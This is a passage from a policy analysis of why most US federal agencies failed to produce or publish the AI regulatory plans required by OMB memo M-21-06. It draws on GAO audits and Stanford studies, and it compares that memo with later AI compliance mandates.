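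OMB had not asked for any of this, because the memo excluded the government's own use of AI. The heading may have caused some of the confusion, because "use case" is also the government's term for AI systems that agencies run themselves. An official who saw it at the top of a form could easily start describing the office's own projects.

One remark in that answer suggests that EPA's "no" to part three was less secure than its "no" to part one. For regulating chemicals and pesticides, EPA expressed particular interest in AI that mimics human behavior affecting people's exposure to chemicals. A pesticide maker might use such a model to estimate how often children touch treated grass, then submit the estimate as evidence that its product is safe. The model would be a private AI application, and EPA would have to decide whether to accept its estimate. EPA could do so without a statute on AI,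 because judging the evidence is already part of deciding on the pesticide. EPA did not mention any company doing this in 2021, so its answer may have been correct at the time. But an official who looked only for laws that name AI would probably miss such a case.

Under part five, EPA reported that it had begun work on AI strategies, starting with technical architecture and internal governance. It committed to being guided by the memo's ten principles and listed them all. It expected to apply them to encouraging AI "within the Agency" and possibly in its regulatory and non-regulatory programs. Encouraging AI within the agency was again outside the memo's scope.

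VA listed more, including AI use cases and three privacy laws that it gave as barriers. OMB had asked for processes, policies and regulations, which an agency can often change itself, whereas only Congress can change a statute. Another problem is that the list of barriers had no column for their purpose. A privacy law may well make it harder to train a model on veterans' medical records, possibly because Congress wanted those records to be hard to share. VA's entry shows a conflict between two of the order's aims, reducing barriers and protecting privacy, but does not resolve it.

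Of the five agencies, only HHS had something to enter in every part of its plan. EPA had clearly fewer entries.

| Part of the template | HHS | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes | 11 | 0 |
| Information collections | 32 | 0 |
| AI use cases | 12 | 0 |
| Regulatory barriers | 10 | 0 |
| Planned regulatory actions | 4 | 0 |

The difference is partly due to the agencies' work. HHS includes the Food and Drug Administration, which was already reviewing medical devices that contain AI, while EPA regulates pollution and chemicals, where AI was mostly a research tool. But the agencies also seem to have read the form differently. EPA looked for "explicit" authority, while HHS probably included general laws that also cover AI products, since it is unlikely to have found eleven statutes written specifically about AI. HHS's reading is looser than OMB's wording but closer to the order's, and it produces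 a more useful list. The number of entries does not show their quality, however, and nearly half of them are the 32 information collections that OMB had already approved one by one.

Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues write that the HHS plan inspired their survey, which they undertook because nobody had yet mapped the federal government's existing powers over AI across the whole economy. They covered the White House, the Departments of Labor and Education, the housing regulators and nine financial bodies, and made more than 80 recommendations for using those agencies' existing powers. Three years after the deadline, they also encouraged the agencies that had not yet responded to OMB to do so.

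The survey relies on the broad reading of "authority", and by 2023 several regulators had publicly adopted it too. In a joint statement that April, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". None of these four agencies had a plan among the five, although by their own account they had authorities that a plan could have listed.

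An outside survey is only a partial substitute for the plans. It was written by people who wanted agencies to regulate AI more and who did not analyze whether each of their proposals would survive a court challenge. They could work out from statutes what an agency might do, but they could not fill in part five, because only the agency knew which rules it was considering.

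## Why did most agencies publish nothing, and what has been done since?

Outside researchers could count only the plans that agencies had posted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, asked agencies for their documents and interviewed their officials between April 2022 and December 2023. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that the Department of Justice had a plan, which the Stanford search had not found.

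### The GAO audit

GAO examined 23 of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, leaving out the Department of Defense, whose AI work it had recently audited. It drew up a list of 18 requirements from one statute, two executive orders and M-21-06, then rated each agency's compliance as full, partial or absent based on the evidence the agency supplied.

Six implementing agencies told GAO that they had regulatory authority over AI applications. Of these, HHS and Justice had developed plans, and the other four had not. GAO recommended that each of the four review its authorities and send OMB a plan, and all four agreed. The table gives their 2023 explanations and the progress GAO recorded in 2024.

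| Agency | Explanation for having no plan | GAO's 2024 update |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Its AI work was largely internal and in research | Open; plan expected by 1 December 2024 |
| Homeland Security | A working group was on it, with no completion date | Open; expected by 31 December 2024 |
| Interior | Limited resources | Open; expected by 1 December 2024 |
| Transportation | The plan was in interagency review | Closed; plan sent to OMB in April 2024 |

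GAO set aside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and treated the other sixteen agencies as having nothing to do, because they reported no regulatory authority over AI. That was lenient, since an implementing agency that regulated anything still had to send OMB a form, even if every answer was "none". Some of the sixteen answers are also hard to believe. Commerce reported no authority over AI, though Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues describe it as actively using its powers over AI. Housing and Urban Development also reported none, though Brookings had criticized its rule on algorithms and disparate impact.

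GAO's results are not quite consistent either. Its table lists Energy and USAID as having met the requirement, but its text names only HHS and Justice. The discrepancy may be left over from a draft, since GAO revised the report after USAID commented that it was not a regulatory authority for AI.

GAO did not say whether Justice had posted its plan. It described the requirement as submitting a plan to OMB and did not separately assess publication. Justice may have kept the plan private or posted it after November 2022, or the Stanford researchers may have missed it. In any case, at least one department had written a plan that the researchers did not find in public.

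### The missing list of agencies

Even before the memo was final, it was unclear which agencies the Select Committee on AI had designated. In January 2020, Broccolo, a lawyer at McDermott Will & Emery, wrote in *US Office of Management and Budget Issues a Memorandum* that, to the firm's knowledge, the committee had not yet decided. Almost three years later, the Stanford researchers asked a committee member which agencies were included and got no answer, according to *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023). The researchers compiled their list of 41 agencies themselves.

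OSTP told GAO that it had designated fourteen of the 23 agencies in the audit: NASA, the National Science Foundation, and every Cabinet department that GAO examined except Labor and Housing and Urban Development. EPA and USAID, two of the five agencies that published a plan, were not among the fourteen, so by OSTP's account they were not required to write one.

With these names it is possible to redo the Stanford count for narrower groups.

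| Group | Agencies | Public plan found, November 2022 | Plan known to exist, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's list | 41 | 5 | 7 |
| Designated agencies in GAO's audit | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Those reporting authority over AI | 6 | 1 | 3 |

In November 2022, 88 percent of agencies in the first group had no public plan, compared with 79 percent in the second and 83 percent in the third. The choice of list therefore makes little difference to the Stanford study's main result, although it looked like the study's weakest part. It matters more for the last column, which shows that half of the agencies with acknowledged powers over AI had produced a plan by April 2024, three years late.

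The lack of a list of implementing agencies probably explains some of the silence among agencies whose status was unclear, and it made it much harder for outsiders to tell who was late. One agency told GAO that it was "likely" an implementing agency, another that it "appears to be" one although neither OSTP nor OMB had informed it, and two did not know. But none of the four agencies without plans gave this as its reason. Homeland Security had set up a working group and Transportation had a plan under review, which suggests that both thought the requirement applied to them.

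GAO recommended that OSTP send agencies a list of those that had to carry out M-21-06. OSTP refused, and its legal counsel replied in November 2023 that the implementing agencies were the members of the Select Committee, that OSTP had told them they were members, and that EO 13859 did not require it to communicate anything further.

GAO conceded the last point, since the order contains no duty to notify, but rejected the first. The order defines implementing agencies by what they do, such as funding AI research or regulating AI applications, "as determined by" the co-chairs, and an agency cannot know what the co-chairs determined unless someone tells it. OSTP officials had also said in June 2023 that they had not notified each agency, and that if anyone had, there was no record of it. GAO's argument is stronger. OSTP's reading of the order is legally defensible, but it makes compliance depend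 on each agency inferring a legal duty from its seat on a committee.

GAO later repeated the recommendation as one of eight priorities for OSTP, and OSTP still disagreed, according to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*. GAO's page of open recommendations, *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, lists it as a priority, with no update from OSTP as of July 2024. The dispute matters slightly less now because GAO named the fourteen agencies in a footnote to its audit. OSTP has still not supplied the shorter list of those that also have relevant regulatory powers.

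### The change of president

President Biden had been in office for four months when the plans were due. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in December 2020 that agency plans could depart from the memo's framework because of the presidential transition.

On his first day in office, Biden signed Executive Order 13992, *Revocation of Certain Executive Orders Concerning Federal Regulation* (White House, 2021), which revoked six Trump orders. One had required agencies to eliminate two old regulations for each new one, and another had set up task forces to enforce that policy, according to Ballotpedia's *Biden revokes Trump executive orders on regulatory practice* (2021). EO 13859 was not among the six, so agencies were still required to send OMB a plan.

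The duty to publish the plan was less secure, because OMB had tied it to the guidance pages of agencies' websites. Executive Order 13891 had required those pages, where agencies had to put all their guidance documents in searchable form, and Biden revoked that order. Agencies no longer had to keep the pages, but M-21-06 still required them to publish their plans. An agency could have posted its plan in any sensible place, as EPA and the Department of Energy did.

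The revocation probably mattered more as a signal. In February 2021, agency officials had a memo about avoiding needless regulation from a president who had just lost an election, and his successor had just called several of his regulatory orders harmful. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that agencies may take a policy less seriously if they doubt it will last, and note that Trump was a lame duck when he issued his December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI. The point also fits the memo, which Vought signed two weeks after the 2020 election.

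The December order suggests that a late order from a defeated president could still get results. It told agencies to publish inventories of the AI they use. Compliance also started badly, and by November 2022 only 17 of 78 parent-level agencies had posted an inventory. But by September 2023, GAO found that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had prepared one and 18 had made it public.

The Chief Information Officers Council issued instructions and a template for the AI use case inventories in October 2021, under Biden, and Congress later wrote the inventory requirement into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. Nobody did anything comparable for the agency plans. The transition hurt M-21-06 mainly because the new administration neither repealed the memorandum nor pursued it.

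### Enforcement and the independent regulators

M-21-06 sets no penalty for a missing plan, and GAO's audit contains no sign that OMB followed up with agencies that had not filed one. GAO marked OMB's duty under the order as fully implemented because OMB had issued the memo after taking comments. It did not recommend that OMB collect the plans or say which agencies had filed.

Lawrence and colleagues cite research suggesting that agencies with many tasks that answer to several authorities tend to neglect duties nobody enforces. Their own experience gives this some support, since eight agencies posted an AI inventory or an explanation for not having one after the researchers released their first findings in December 2022. The researchers had criticized the missing plans in the same report, but they mention no new plans.

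GAO's audit prompted at most one agency to submit a plan. Transportation sent its plan to OMB four months after the audit came out, but the plan had already been in review. Agriculture, Homeland Security and Interior agreed with GAO and then set a deadline of December 2024. Homeland Security had earlier promised to finish by July and had said it would rely on Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI to complete the work. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

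None of the nineteen independent regulatory agencies that Stanford checked had published a plan. OMB had less hold over them than over other agencies, because it did not review their rules in 2020 and so could not use a review to ask about a missing plan. They also may not have been covered by the requirement. OSTP did not designate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the only one of the nineteen in GAO's audit, and OSTP's position on the other eighteen is not public. More importantly, weak control over independent agencies cannot explain why twelve of the fifteen Cabinet departments, which answer directly to the president, had not published a plan either.

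### Was it a lack of capacity?

The Stanford researchers blame "a resource shortage, a leadership vacuum, and a capacity gap", and say vague instructions made these problems worse. They link the resource shortage and the capacity gap to hiring. By one estimate, about 60 percent of new PhDs in machine learning went into industry in 2020, 24 percent into academia, and less than 2 percent into government. They also think HHS wrote such a full plan because it had already done substantial work on an AI strategy and a guide to trustworthy AI, and because the Food and Drug Administration had an action plan for AI-based medical devices.

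Interior's explanation to GAO fits this diagnosis. But the form was two pages long, "none" was an acceptable answer, and a single sentence sufficed for the Department of Energy. Filling it in called more for a lawyer who knew the agency's statutes than for an expert in machine learning. The same agencies also produced AI inventories, which required finding out what dozens of offices were doing with software. Lack of capacity could well explain why some plans were thin, but it seems a poor explanation for missing plans unless "capacity" includes having a senior official who cares whether the form is submitted. That is closer to the leadership vacuum explanation, which the evidence supports better, though the researchers do not claim to have ruled out the alternatives.

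Another possible cause, which these studies discuss less, is that officials kept confusing the regulation of AI with the government's use of it. Agriculture told GAO it had no plan because its AI work was mostly internal, but M-21-06 was about AI outside the federal government. EPA had filled much of its form with its own research projects. In July 2024 Commerce told GAO that it would check its inventory of government AI for consistency with M-21-06, which does not apply to government AI. GAO made a similar mistake in one of its tables, which describes a statutory duty to plan for government use of AI as a duty to comply with "the memorandum on regulation".

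If Agriculture and Commerce were typical, some agencies may have handed the memo to their technology offices, whose staff know about the agency's computers but not its rulemaking powers. GAO did its interviews largely through the same offices, so it might not have noticed this.

### Is the memo still in force?

M-21-06 apparently remained in effect after the Trump administration left office in 2021. Biden left EO 13859 in place, and GAO was still holding agencies to the memo in the summer of 2024. OMB's later AI memos cover the government's own use of AI and do not replace M-21-06.

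After Trump returned to office, an order in the Federal Register (2025) rescinded EO 13992, which had revoked the six earlier orders. The new order did not explicitly revive them, and cancelling a revocation does not obviously do so. The old requirement for guidance pages may or may not be back, but OMB's instruction to publish the plans does not depend on it.

The Department of Transportation's plan is the only one known to date from after the Stanford search, and GAO says only that the department sent it to OMB. GAO gives no date for the Justice Department's plan. The three departments with open recommendations were all due to finish in December 2024, weeks before the presidency changed hands again.

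### Later plans that agencies did publish

Agencies have done better with plans for their own use of AI. In March 2024, OMB issued M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which required each agency to publish a "compliance plan" within 180 days. In April 2025, under Trump, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which asked for new plans on the same timetable.

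The Department of Transportation had to respond to all three memos, which allows a comparison. It took almost three and a half years to send OMB its plan under M-21-06, but it met the deadlines for the next two memos, under presidents with quite different views on AI. *US Department of Transportation (DOT) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Horton, 2024) is dated 24 September 2024, exactly 180 days after OMB issued the memo. *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2025) followed in September 2025, again about when it was due, and endorses that memo's "pro-innovation, America-first approach".

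Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) looked at 266 agencies, using public information up to 20 October 2024, and found progress compared with the earlier mandates. But FedScoop quotes the researchers as saying that AI governance was still "hindered by limited transparency, resource constraints, and inconsistencies in meeting mandates".

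Several differences in design probably helped:

- Congress had required the compliance plans in the AI in Government Act of 2020, including their publication. The duty to publish a plan under M-21-06 came only from OMB.
- An agency that did not use AI and did not expect to had to publish a written statement saying so. Silence under M-24-10 therefore meant non-compliance, whereas under M-21-06 it could mean that the agency was not covered.
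- Each agency had to name a chief AI officer. At Transportation, the acting holder of that post prepared the 2024 plan.
- An agency that ignored the minimum practices for risky systems had to stop using them, so officials who wanted to keep their software had a reason to read the memo.
- The plans recur every two years, so an agency that skips one will soon face the question again.

M-21-06 came with a template, but few agencies used it, so having one was not the deciding factor in whether they published plans. In May 2024, GAO noted that OMB had not yet provided a template for the new plans.

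The comparison is limited because the later memos ask for something easier. An agency controls its own software and can promise to manage it better without upsetting any company. A plan under M-21-06 could publicly commit the agency to regulating an industry or to dropping a rule that somebody values. Better design might have produced many more plans in 2021 without making them more candid.

### Asking the public instead

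The White House has since returned to the question in part four of the form, which asked about rules that hinder AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, directed OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations do so. It also directed OMB to work with agencies to identify, revise or repeal those rules. OSTP published its request for information in September 2025 and took comments for a month. It asked people to name the AI activity being held back, cite the rule responsible, and point out any waivers or exemptions agencies could use.

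OSTP's 2025 request avoids the main weakness of the agency plans, since OSTP does not have to wait for agencies to report on themselves, and companies have a strong incentive to answer. That incentive can also make the answers one-sided, because a company knows what a rule costs it but may not know, or want to mention, what the rule prevents. The request asked only about barriers, whereas M-21-06 had asked each agency to report its legal powers and the regulations it was considering as well. This increases the imbalance that Brookings saw in the memo.

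The second Trump administration has gone well beyond the memo on state law, too. OMB had said only that agencies might sometimes use their existing powers against burdensome state laws. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", Trump set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the onerous ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. He also asked for draft legislation to override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. Like the memo, the order cannot itself override a state law, and by requesting legislation the administration tacitly admits that it needs Congress to do so.
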